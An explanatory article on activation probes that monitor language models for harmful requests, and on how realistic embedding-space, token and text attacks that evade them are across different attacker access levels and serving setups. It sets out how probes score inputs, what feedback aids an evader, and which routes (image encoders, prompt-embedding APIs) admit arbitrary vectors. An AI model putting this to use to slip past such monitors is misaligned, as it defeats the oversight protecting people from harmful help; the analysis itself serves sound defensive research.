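# Embedding-Space and Token-Only Attacks on Activation Probes

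## Activation probes and three kinds of attacker input

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal state of a language model (the monitored model) and estimates whether a given property, such as harmful intent, is present. AI companies train probes to detect requests for help with things such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The probe runs alongside the monitored model, and if the probe's score is high enough, the company can block the reply or send the conversation for further review.

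An attacker wants to get harmful help from the model without triggering the probe, and the attacks they can try depend on what input the system accepts. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can feed it arbitrary numbers in place of words, while a customer of a chat service can usually send only text. In practice, it matters whether a probe that fails against arbitrary numbers still works against anything a person can type.

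### From a prompt to a score

When a user types a question of about fifteen words, a program called a tokenizer splits it into perhaps twenty tokens. Tokens are entries in the model's fixed vocabulary, usually words or parts of words. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* lists a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens for Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of 5,376 numbers. The question is now a grid of 20 rows and 5,376 columns, and the rest of the model works only with these numbers.

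Sixty layers then rework the grid one after another. At each layer the row for one token takes in information from the rows before it, so a late row can come to reflect what the whole question is about. The rows that leave a layer are that layer's activations. The model needs them to compute its reply, and a probe takes a copy. In the simplest case, the linear probe, the calculation for one activation vector x is

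p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x. The product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. This total, called the logit, can take any value. The sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95, and −3 becomes about 0.05. Geometrically, w defines a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far x lies along that direction, so changes to x at right angles to w do not affect the score.

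A developer finds w and b by running labelled examples through the monitored model, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusting the probe until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng et al.) used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. Developers differ over which layer to read. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) joined the activations of all layers into one long x, and got worse results with fewer layers.

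The developer turns a probe's score into a decision by setting a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rule. An input is flagged if its score exceeds a number τ, which the developer picks on validation data before the test begins.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so the probe adds only the sum above. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, while passing the same token through Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate classifier, takes about 8 billion. Their probe estimate counts one multiplication and one addition per activation and assumes 46 layers of width 4,096. According to Ji (2025), *Gemma explained*, the model actually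 has 62 layers of width 5,376, which raises the probe's total to about 667,000 operations. The separate classifier still needs some 12,000 times as many. Complete systems also save computation this way. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company's probe-based system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its earlier classifiers.

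### Many positions, one verdict

A prompt of a thousand tokens gives a thousand logits, and the developer needs one answer. Three ways of combining them recur in the literature. The mean adds up the logits and divides by their number. The maximum keeps the highest. The exponential moving average goes through the prompt from left to right and updates a running value m at each token,

m_t = α·z_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1),

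where z_t is the logit at position t and α sets how fast old evidence fades. The final score is the highest value that m reaches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues settled on α = 0.5.

A hypothetical example shows how much the mean, the maximum and the moving average can differ. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful request that occupies 20 consecutive tokens, each with a logit of 4, while every other token has a logit of −2. The mean is −1.88 and the maximum is 4. The moving average rises to 1, then 2.5, then 3.25, and ends up close to 4. In a harmless prompt where one token, an alarming technical term, has a logit of 4 and every other token has a logit of −2, the maximum is also 4, but the moving average peaks at 1. With a threshold of 2, the mean misses the harmful request, the maximum flags both prompts, and the moving average flags only the harmful one.

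Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts about cyberattacks, then tested them on harmful requests buried in very long stretches of code. The mean probe missed 99.13% of these requests. The moving-average probe missed only 1.73%, but it raised more false alarms than most developers would accept: it flagged 13.55% of long harmless inputs, against 0.5% for the mean probe, and 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

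On shorter material the ranking can reverse. McKenzie and colleagues looked for "high-stakes" conversations, ones that could lead to significant harm, and found that the plain mean did about as well as averages with learned or score-based weights. The maximum was less consistent, and a probe on the last token alone did badly. Length probably explains part of the difference. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that those examples average about 300 tokens, while their own conversations about chemical and biological weapons average about 3,000. In a long scientific conversation, the problem is usually a stray word, because harmless experts use the same vocabulary as people with bad intentions. He and colleagues average the logits over windows of 16 tokens and base the score on the eight highest windows, so that one spike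 cannot determine the score by itself.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tests a probe on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts. At the chosen threshold, the probe flags 10 of the harmless prompts and 43 of the harmful ones. The false positive rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is 57 out of 100, or 57%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe catches, here 43%, and equals 100% minus the miss rate. Researchers often report "recall at a 1% false positive rate", meaning that they adjust the threshold until the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, then measure the share of harmful prompts it catches.

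McKenzie and colleagues measured the 43% in this example for their best probe at that setting. The best full language model they tried as a monitor reached 55%.

A probe's miss rate means little without its false positive rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that falsely flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold was tightened to 1%. The same probe scored 0.979 on AUROC, a common summary measure that gives the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch most positive examples at the low false positive rates developers have to use.

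Probes have to work at low false positive rates because almost all traffic is harmless. If a service receives a million prompts and 100 of them are harmful, a probe with a 1% false positive rate that catches 43 of the harmful prompts also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Developers can accept that if a flag only sends the conversation to a slower, better classifier, but not if it means a refusal. For this reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared their classifiers at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

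### What counts as evasion

To evade a probe, an attacker needs an input that keeps the probe's score below its threshold and still gets the monitored model to do what the attacker wants. An empty prompt, for example, meets only the first condition.

Kramár and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the monitor does not flag the input and a second model judges the reply harmful. They check the reply because their attacks rewrite a harmful request as an innocent-looking story, which could make the request itself harmless. The reply must be at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also grade the content of replies, and they treat an attack as blocked if the classifier raises a flag at any point while the model is writing.

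The second condition limits attackers in practice. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using two disguises of the kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who uses these disguises is in effect getting answers from a much weaker model. Because the loss differs so much between the two, the researchers warn that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

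In the running example, the probe missed 57 of 100 harmful prompts. If the model refused 20 of those and gave useless replies to another 22, only 15 attacks worked, and the miss rate alone would overstate the attacker's success almost fourfold.

The two conditions are also harder to separate for a probe than for an outside classifier, because the probe reads the same state the model uses to compose its reply. An attacker has to shift that state enough to lower the score without losing the meaning of the request. This might make evasion difficult, but the shared state might also help the attacker, who has one system to work on instead of two. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is targeting.

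### Vectors, tokens and readable text

In an embedding-space attack, the attacker supplies vectors directly to the model's layers in place of token embeddings, whether or not they match any token. The layers process these vectors as they would any others, without checking them against the vocabulary. Gemma 3 relies on this to handle images. Ji explains that an image encoder supplies 256 vectors per image, which the language model processes as it would tokens.

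A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen input vectors. The idea began as a way to adapt a model to a new task by training few parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so the developer has to keep a full copy of the model for every task. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) froze the weights and trained only a short prefix of vectors at every layer, equal to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified the method by training vectors only at the input, which is the form relevant here. For an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 adjustable numbers. At that model size, the method matched full fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks.

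An attacker can use the same technique and change only the training objective. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes embedding-space attacks as impractical in the real world, since most systems accept only text, but extremely fast for researchers with access to the model's weights.

A token attack can use only tokens from the model's vocabulary. At each position, an attacker of Gemma 4 31B can choose from 262,144 tokens. Neighbouring tokens need not make sense together, and they usually don't. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes the typical result of an unconstrained search as a gibberish string.

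A natural-language attack uses only text that a person could read and might write. Any such text is a sequence of tokens, and each token has an embedding, so an attacker who can submit embedding vectors can also carry out any attack that works in text. An attacker limited to text cannot carry out every attack that is possible with vectors.

The border between gibberish and readable text is blurry, so researchers need a measure to enforce it. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. From these counts they compute the perplexity of every eight-token window in a prompt, which is the geometric mean of the inverse probability of each token given the one before. Rare pairs raise the perplexity. They set the limit at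 38,276, which passes 99.9% of normal text. Stricter filters flag more harmless prompts, and one evaluated in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* flagged about one in ten. Because Boreiko and colleagues' test uses only neighbouring pairs, a string can pass it and still read as nonsense, so passing does not by itself make something a natural-language attack.

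## Who can submit vectors and who can submit only text

Public interfaces to language models typically don't let users supply embeddings, as Zou, Wang and colleagues noted in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They also noted that an optimised soft prompt typically does not correspond to any sequence of tokens, so an attacker cannot turn it into text. An attacker who has found vectors that get past a probe therefore still needs a system that accepts vectors as input.

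Attackers also differ in what they know about the monitored model and the probe, and in what they learn from each attempt. An attacker can know every weight of a model and still be able to send it only text.

### What a customer can see

The weakest attacker sends text and gets no feedback. A customer is in this position if the provider uses probes only to select conversations for later review. The model answers as usual, and any consequences come later and affect the whole account. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic recently revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported accounts. An account holder learns from such a ban that something drew attention, but not which message did or which of the company's monitors flagged it.

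A customer who can submit only text can still type anything, including gibberish, so natural-language attacks and most token attacks are possible. But the customer doesn't fully control the tokens, because the tokenizer splits the text. If its vocabulary contains "c", "at" and "cat", typing "cat" normally produces the single token "cat" rather than "c" followed by "at". A token attack that someone developed on their own machine can therefore fail when they send it as text.

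A provider that blocks replies immediately reveals more to an attacker. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails, which flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. If the probe alone decided whether to block a reply, each attempt would show the attacker whether the score was above or below the threshold, which is at most one bit of information. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker could not distinguish a prompt that scores 0.51 from one that scores 0.99.

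In practice the signal is less clear. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both deploy cascades, in which a slower classifier checks whatever a probe flags. The customer sees only the final decision, so if an answer comes through, they cannot tell whether the probe missed the prompt or the classifier cleared it after the probe flagged it. A refusal can be ambiguous too, because the model may have declined on its own. Attempts are also risky, because the provider records each blocked message against the customer's account and can close the account.

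An attacker with score access sees the number itself. A score with four decimal places can take about 10,000 values, so one attempt can reveal up to 13 bits instead of one. More importantly, the attacker can see small improvements. If a change of wording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.94, the provider still blocks the message, but the attacker knows the change helped.

Ordinary customers have no use for the probe's score, and a provider has good reason to keep it private. Realistically, only the developer's own testers and any outside testers the developer chooses have access to it. A service that returned the score with each reply would give every customer access. An attacker who can see the score can still submit only text.

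### A known model behind a secret probe

Some companies, called hosts here, run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to them. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so a host's customer can know the model's tokenizer, embedding table and every layer. If the host monitors the model with a private probe, the customer knows nothing about that probe.

*The Open-Weight Problem* says that open-weight models have no built-in monitoring once someone has downloaded them, except possibly in cloud-hosted deployments. A cloud host could run a probe to detect harmful requests. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents similar probes that detect when a model cheats at its task to earn a reward, and the company describes them as efficient enough for real-time use at scale.

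For a linear probe on one layer of a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, the host's only secret numbers would be 5,376 weights, the constant b and the threshold. The customer also doesn't know which layer the probe reads or how the host combines the scores of different tokens. But the customer can run their own copy of the model and see its activations for any prompt. These will be close to the activations on the host's machines, unless the host has fine-tuned the model or runs it at a different numerical precision.

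The customer could also train a stand-in probe on their own examples, but how much they learn from it depends on how similar it is to the host's probe. Suppose v is the direction of the stand-in probe and w the direction of the host's probe, both scaled to length 1. If an activation moves a distance d against v, it moves d × (w·v) against w. If w·v is 0.9, 90% of the shift carries over to the host's probe, but if it is 0.1, only 10% does, and a prompt that passes the stand-in probe may still trigger the host's. Probes trained on similar examples might well have similar directions, but the customer can't check this without testing prompts on the host.

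The host can also easily replace its probe without changing the model's weights, so customers would notice no difference in the answers. A stand-in that matched the old probe might not match the new one.

On their own hardware, the customer can feed the model any vectors they like, including a soft prompt optimised against the stand-in. They cannot send that soft prompt to a host that accepts only text. They would have to replace each vector with the nearest real token, after which the attack might no longer work, or search among tokens from the start. Knowing the weights helps with either approach, but it doesn't let them submit vectors to the host.

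The model's weights are public, so an attacker blocked by one host can look for another that runs no probe, or rent a computer and run the model themselves. A secret probe on an open-weight model therefore matters most when the model is too large for the attacker to run and most hosts monitor their customers.

### The attacker who could remove the probe

An attacker with white-box access knows the weights of both the monitored model and the probe. Developers have this access to their own systems. Academic researchers have it when they train a probe on a downloaded model, as McKenzie and colleagues did with Llama-3.3-70B. A thief who copied both sets of weights would have it too. All three run the model on machines they control, so they can give it text, arbitrary token sequences or vectors.

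The main argument against taking embedding-space attacks on probes seriously is that people who can feed vectors to a model normally have no reason to evade the probe. To feed in vectors, a person normally has to control the program that runs the model, and that program also runs the probe. The probe only reads a copy of the activations, so that person can delete it and get exactly the same answers.

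Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards a company can put around a model it runs itself are "effectively meaningless" once users have the weights. An attacker may not lose much by using a downloaded model. *The Open-Weight Problem* puts the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at roughly three months. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 is weaker overall than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects. An attacker who finds such a model good enough does not have to get past AI companies' probes.

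The argument applies to probes and other monitors that run beside the model, but not to the model's own refusals. A model learns to refuse harmful requests during training, and this behavior is part of its weights, so a person who runs their own copy can't remove it by leaving out a separate program. Submitting vectors could be useful to that person, although there are other ways to bypass refusals, such as "abliteration", a procedure that removes a model's safety constraints. Evidence that embedding-space attacks defeat refusals in downloaded models therefore shows a real risk, but it doesn't show that anyone would use such attacks against a probe.

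An attacker can also have white-box knowledge without controlling the machine. If a host published its probe's weights, or an employee leaked them, outsiders would know everything about the system but could still send it only text. They could calculate any prompt's score before sending it. This would be much worse for the host than keeping the probe secret, but outsiders still could not mount an embedding-space attack.

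An embedding-space attack on a probe matters outside the laboratory only if someone other than the attacker runs the probe and accepts continuous input. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control by changing its activations, and asked whether anyone could do this in practice. Fort accepted that users normally have access only to tokens, but named two prominent exceptions: models that take images and systems that retrieve documents as vectors. Some current serving software is a third exception because it accepts embeddings as a prompt.

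### Images and audio

A customer of a chat service can send it nearly continuous data by uploading a picture. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, each a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker can change any of these by one, which nobody would see, and slightly shift the vectors that the image encoder produces. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because replacing a token swaps its whole embedding for another.

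Sound works in much the same way. A recording is a list of numbers that give the air pressure at each moment, and a model that takes audio can convert them into vectors with its own encoder.

An attacker who uploads a picture can change the vectors the model receives only through the image encoder, so Fort's claim that image input allows an attacker to modify activations directly is too strong in this case. Gemma 3 27B receives 256 vectors for each image, and an attacker who could write them freely would have about 1.4 million numbers to set. A picture may contain even more numbers, but many combinations of vectors do not correspond to any picture.

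Suppose, for example, that the encoder describes each part of the image with 1,000 numbers and then multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get the 5,376 numbers that the language model expects. Every vector it can produce lies in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions. If lowering the probe's score required moving the input vectors at right angles to this subspace, no image could produce that movement. The later layers transform and mix the vectors nonlinearly, so the attacker might still get a similar effect deeper in the model. Encoders also commonly rescale their outputs, which keeps an attacker from making a vector extremely long.

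In a typical image encoder, each output vector depends on many pixels and each pixel affects many output vectors, so the attacker cannot change one vector without changing others. The service may also shrink or compress the image before encoding it, which can erase very small changes. The image vectors go into positions reserved for them, while the prompt's text still consists of ordinary token embeddings.

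Some systems prevent attackers from submitting continuous vectors through images or audio. They replace each piece of an image or recording with the closest entry in a fixed list and pass on only that entry. The attacker is then limited to a finite vocabulary, as with text, but one made of image or sound fragments instead of words.

Where the route is open, the attacker's knowledge of the encoder matters a great deal. The attacker would ideally have the encoder's weights to work out which pixels to change. Customers of a closed model don't have them, but customers of a host that runs an open-weight model with image input do, and they know the language model too. This is probably the most realistic setting for something close to an embedding-space attack. The host runs the probe, which would still be secret and which the customer cannot remove, but the customer can send nearly continuous data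 through an encoder they know in full.

Fort's own experiments changed activations directly inside text models. They indicate what an attacker could do with complete control over the vectors, but they do not measure how much of that control would remain if the attacker had to work through an image encoder.

The page *multimodal inputs*, from the 2025 documentation of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, shows how to bypass the encoder by giving a model precomputed image embeddings instead of a picture. Whoever supplies the embeddings can write the vectors directly, without the encoder's limits. But the example is for someone who runs the model in their own program and could therefore leave out the probe.

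### Retrieval systems that insert vectors

A retrieval system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. Fort, citing a 2022 design by Borgeaud and colleagues, described a strategy common at the time in which the system encodes the retrieved passages as vectors and adds them to the model's activations without turning them into tokens. Fort argued that whoever controls the retrieval pipeline has direct access to the activations.

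Usually, though, the operator of the service controls the pipeline and can also remove the probe. Outsiders are more likely to be able to plant a document in the collection that the system searches, for example by publishing a web page. They then control the document's text but not the encoder that turns it into vectors. They have less freedom than a customer who uploads a picture, because words can't be adjusted as finely as pixel values.

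An outsider can control the vectors directly only in a more unusual arrangement, such as when one company runs the model and the probe while another supplies the retrieved passages as vectors. A dishonest employee of the supplier, or someone who had broken into its systems, could then send arbitrary vectors to the model but couldn't tamper with the probe.

Many retrieval systems today avoid submitting vectors by pasting the retrieved text into the prompt, where the tokenizer handles it like any other text. The design that feeds vectors straight into the model still exists, however. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, updated in June 2026, gives retrieval pipelines and image encoders as examples of systems whose output an operator may want to submit this way. Neuron is Amazon's software for running models on its own AI chips.

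### Services that accept prompt embeddings

Prompt embeddings are vectors that a user sends instead of a written prompt. A server that accepts them from customers gives those customers everything an embedding-space attack requires. Several widely used programs now accept prompt embeddings, and vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes two ways to send them.

In the older, simpler Completions API, the caller supplies a formatted prompt as vectors, including any system prompt and the markers that separate the speakers. In the Chat Completions API, which chat applications normally use, the caller can place blocks of vectors between pieces of text in any message, and the server adds the formatting. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation described vector input only for the Completions API.

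The server does not reject or ignore vectors for failing to match tokens. The quick-start example in *prompt embeddings*, which NVIDIA wrote for its Dynamo software, sends ten vectors of 4,096 random numbers each, which would almost certainly match no token in a vocabulary.

In AWS's version, the server keeps a list that marks each position as either a token or a supplied vector. It looks up embeddings for the tokens and uses the supplied vectors as they are. Every position in the model's reply counts as a token, so a caller can choose vectors for the prompt but not for the reply. A probe that also reads the reply therefore uses activations at positions where the attacker did not directly choose the input. The attacker's vectors can still influence these activations, which depend on the whole prompt.

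All these programs leave the feature off by default. vLLM advises operators to enable it only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. This warning is about reliability, not misuse, but an operator who follows it would also reject vectors from the untrustworthy customers who make a probe for harmful requests necessary.

An operator may have reasons to be less strict. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, which covers the company's NIM software, presents embedding input as a way to protect privacy, because an application can send the server vectors instead of sensitive text. NVIDIA also describes a proxy program between the customer and the model that can convert the text. If customers can send the proxy only text, they are in the same position as customers of any chat service. In NVIDIA's diagram, however, the proxy accepts either text or finished embeddings.

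Privacy of this kind would also make an activation probe more attractive to the operator, because a probe still works when the prompt arrives as vectors, while a filter that needs the written prompt does not. So the operator might rely on the probe most in the setting where customers have the greatest freedom to attack it.

The operator could compare every incoming vector with the model's embedding table and refuse any that do not match a token, which would limit attackers to token attacks. But this would defeat much of the purpose of accepting vectors. If every vector matches a token, the operator can look up the tokens and read the prompt, so submitting vectors would not keep it private. The check would also reject the output of image encoders and custom embedding models, which are among the main reasons for accepting vectors.

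Stored soft prompts are a related route that seems to be closing. vLLM once let operators load pretrained soft prompts, which it called prompt adapters. Red Hat, which distributes vLLM to businesses, marked the option as deprecated in an older list of settings, and a later version of the list, *vLLM server arguments*, no longer has it in the same place. The operator chose which soft prompts to load, so the option would have helped an attacker only if a service had let customers upload their own.

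The documentation shows what operators can do with the software, but not how many offer those capabilities to the public. The remark by Zou and colleagues about public interfaces still seems right for customers of ordinary chat services. The people most likely to have access to prompt embeddings are employees of a company that runs its own server, business customers with a special arrangement, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts.

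### How realistic the threat is

Researchers disagree more about what these facts imply than about the facts themselves. Beyer and colleagues call embedding-space attacks impractical in the real world. That is fair for a typical customer, but it leaves out servers that accept prompt embeddings and images, which many ordinary customers can send. Fort, by contrast, overstates the attacker's access by treating an uploaded image as direct control of the activations.

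Researchers who consider embedding-space attacks unrealistic can still have a good reason to run them. In experiments on whether models refuse harmful requests, Beyer and colleagues needed an average of 1,731 seconds on a high-end graphics processor to run six text-based attacks on a single prompt. An embedding-space attack took about five seconds, making it roughly 350 times faster. They used it to predict how models would fare against the slower attacks, and they mention that developers can also use it for adversarial training. Both uses can be worthwhile even if no customer could ever submit vectors, as long as the results carry over to text. Beyer and colleagues tested whether they do for refusals, but not for probes.

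A developer might also want to test the worst case. Every text prompt is a sequence of vectors, so if no sequence of vectors of a given length evades a probe, no text of that length does either. The developer would not have to guess which tricks attackers will think of, and the result would still hold if the service later began to accept images or prompt embeddings.

This reasoning works in one direction only. Even if vectors get past the probe every time, text might do so every time or almost never, because the successful vectors may be far from any token. It is also hard to show that no vectors get past the probe, because a search that finds none may have been too weak. To claim the guarantee, the developer would need a mathematical proof that covers all the vectors in question.

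How much embedding-space tests should matter to a developer therefore depends on which inputs the service accepts. For a chat service that accepts only text, a probe's failure against vectors is a reason to test text attacks more thoroughly, but it doesn't show that a customer could defeat the probe. If the service accepts images, the developer should test with images that go through the real encoder, since unrestricted vectors allow changes that an attacker couldn't make. Only a service that accepts prompt embeddings from people it doesn't trust is exposed to the full embedding-space attack.

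The table lists the access levels and the two arrangements that let a customer send continuous input to a system someone else runs.

| Access level | Input the attacker can submit | Feedback from the probe | Realistic holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with no feedback | Readable text or gibberish | None, apart from a possible ban later | Customer of a service that reviews flagged conversations afterwards |
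| Text with a visible block or pass | Readable text or gibberish | At most one bit per attempt, often ambiguous | Customer of a service that blocks replies |
| Text with score access | Readable text or gibberish | The score for each attempt | The developer's own testers and invited outside testers |
| Open-weight model, secret probe | Text to the host; anything on the attacker's own copy | Usually none or a visible block; full activations at home, but no real score | Customer of a host that monitors an open-weight model |
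| Service that accepts images or audio | Text, plus nearly continuous data that passes through an encoder | Usually none or a visible block | Customer of a chat service or host with image or audio input |
| Server that accepts prompt embeddings | Text and arbitrary vectors | Depends on the operator | Employee, business customer or intruder with access to a server that has the feature turned on |
| Full white-box access | Text, any token sequence and arbitrary vectors | Score and all internal calculations | Developer, academic researcher or thief, each of whom could also remove the probe |

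## What vectors can reach that tokens cannot

Suppose three attackers can each fill 20 positions in a prompt. The first may write only readable text, the second may use any tokens, and the third may supply any vectors. Every readable text is a sequence of tokens, and every sequence of tokens is embedded as a sequence of vectors, so the second attacker can do everything the first can, and the third can do everything the second can.

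Let m be the lowest probe score an attacker can reach while the monitored model still does what the attacker wants. Giving an attacker more inputs to choose from can lower m or leave it unchanged. It can't raise m, because the input that gave the old minimum is still available. Therefore

m(vectors) ≤ m(tokens) ≤ m(readable text).

An attacker can evade the probe whenever m is at or below the threshold. The inequality gives only the order of the three values, which could be far apart or equal. It also describes the best inputs that exist, which an attacker still has to find, so a poor search over vectors can do worse than a good search over tokens.

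Li and Liang used an early form of this argument in their work on adapting models to new tasks. They treated freely trained input vectors as an upper bound on what an optimised text prompt could achieve, because the prompt has to match the embedding of a real word at every position. These vectors did significantly worse than their own method, which sets vectors at every layer. An embedding-space attacker, who controls only the input, likewise has less control than someone who can write into the later layers.

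### An example with two coordinates

An invented example with two coordinates shows how the three attackers differ, though real embeddings have thousands. The whole prompt is one vector x = (x₁, x₂). The probe computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ and flags the prompt if the score is above −1. The model does what the attacker wants if x₁ is at least 0.5. The vocabulary has four tokens, and only one of them, A, is readable.

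| Token | Vector | Probe score | Flagged | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (readable) | (1, 0) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | Yes | No |
| C | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.2 | Yes | No |
| D | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | Yes | Yes |

An attacker limited to readable text can only send A, which scores 3. A token attacker can send D, which lowers the score to −0.5. The probe flags both because their scores are above −1.

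Now suppose the attacker can send any vector within distance 1 of A. The score falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), and moving distance 1 that way gives (0.4, −0.8), which scores −2. But x₁ is below 0.5 there, so the task fails. The lowest-scoring vector that still completes the task has x₁ = 0.5. The distance limit then requires 0.5² + x₂² ≤ 1, so x₂ can go down to −√0.75, or about −0.866. The score at (0.5, −0.866) is 1.5 − 3.464, or about −1.96. The probe doesn't flag this vector, and its score is only about 0.04 higher than the lowest score possible without the task requirement.

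If this attacker could send only text, they might project the vector to tokens by replacing it with the nearest real token. The nearest token to (0.5, −0.866) is D, at a distance of 0.366. D scores −0.5, so the probe flags it and the attack fails.

Real soft prompts have a similar problem. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* that replacing a soft prompt's vectors with the nearest tokens produces gibberish and loses all the performance the soft prompt had gained. One reason is that tokens are sparse in embedding space, so the nearest one is probably far away. Gemma 4 31B has 2¹⁸ tokens, enough to put one on every corner of an 18-dimensional cube, but its embeddings have 5,376 dimensions. Patel and colleagues also point out that a model is trained only on token embeddings, so its behaviour between them may be very irregular. Even a vector close to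 a token might not act like that token.

### When the vector attacker does worse

The set argument fails if the vector attacker has to stay close to an existing prompt. Suppose the attacker in the example may move only 0.5 from A. The best vector is then (0.7, −0.4), which scores 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5. The token attacker does better with D, which scores −0.5 but is 0.707 from A and so outside the vector attacker's limit. The vector attacker needs a limit of 0.7 to match D's score and 0.8 to get past the probe.

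This can mislead a developer. If the developer had set the threshold at 0 instead of −1 and tested the probe against every vector within 0.5 of A, the lowest score would have been 0.5. The probe would have flagged every vector and appeared safe, but an attacker could still have gotten past it by typing D.

Researchers use tight limits of this kind. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) compare two sets of changes to a prompt x of n tokens. In a suffix attack, the attacker appends any m tokens to x without changing it. In their continuous attack, the attacker appends nothing but shifts each embedding E(vᵢ) by a vector δᵢ of length at most ε. They set ε between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of the model's token embeddings.

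Two tokens whose embeddings have average length and point at right angles to each other are 1.41 average lengths apart, which is 14 to 28 times the permitted shift. Replacing one with the other is therefore far outside the continuous set. Adding a suffix is outside it too, because a suffix adds positions. No suffix can reproduce a small shift in the embeddings of x itself, so neither set contains the other, and a result for one doesn't put a limit on the other. Xhonneux and colleagues use the small shifts for adversarial training, where their main advantage is that they take little compute.

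The number of positions an attack can change also matters. Suppose a tester attaches a soft prompt of five vectors to a harmful request of 20 tokens. On Gemma 4 31B, this gives the tester 26,880 freely adjustable numbers, but the request's 20 tokens stay the same. A person writing text can replace all 20 tokens or turn the request into a 500-word story. To cover everything that person could send, the tester would have to let the vectors vary at every position and repeat the test for every length the service accepts. A probe that withstands small shifts or a short soft prompt may still fail against a longer or completely rewritten text.

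### Six vectors against every six-token prompt

Nobody can try every token sequence on a large model, so researchers compare the best vectors and the best tokens their searches found. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) studied a case small enough to try every token sequence. Their vocabulary had two tokens, heads and tails. They trained small networks to predict the next flip of coins with unknown biases, then looked for the six-position prefix that would best help a network predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

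Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 (2⁶) six-token prefixes that a two-token vocabulary allows, and none brought the network to the best possible performance on that coin. A prefix of six freely trained vectors did, both in a Transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) and in an LSTM (an older design).

The tokens fell short because six flips cannot produce a stable prediction of 20% heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal predicted probability of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). After six flips, this is 12.5% with no heads and 25% with one, so no sequence gives 20%. The prediction also shifts easily after so few flips. If the prefix contains one head and the next flip is also heads, it rises from 25% to 33%. The six vectors put the network into a state in which it predicted about as well as if it already knew the coin's bias.

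The vectors had a clear advantage at equal length, but a token prompt about 16 times as long could largely make up for it. After 98 flips with 19 heads, the ideal prediction is exactly 20%, and another head raises it only to 20.8%. Genewein and colleagues show that a long enough token sequence can always bring an ideal predictor close to the best performance if the target is a single task covered in its training.

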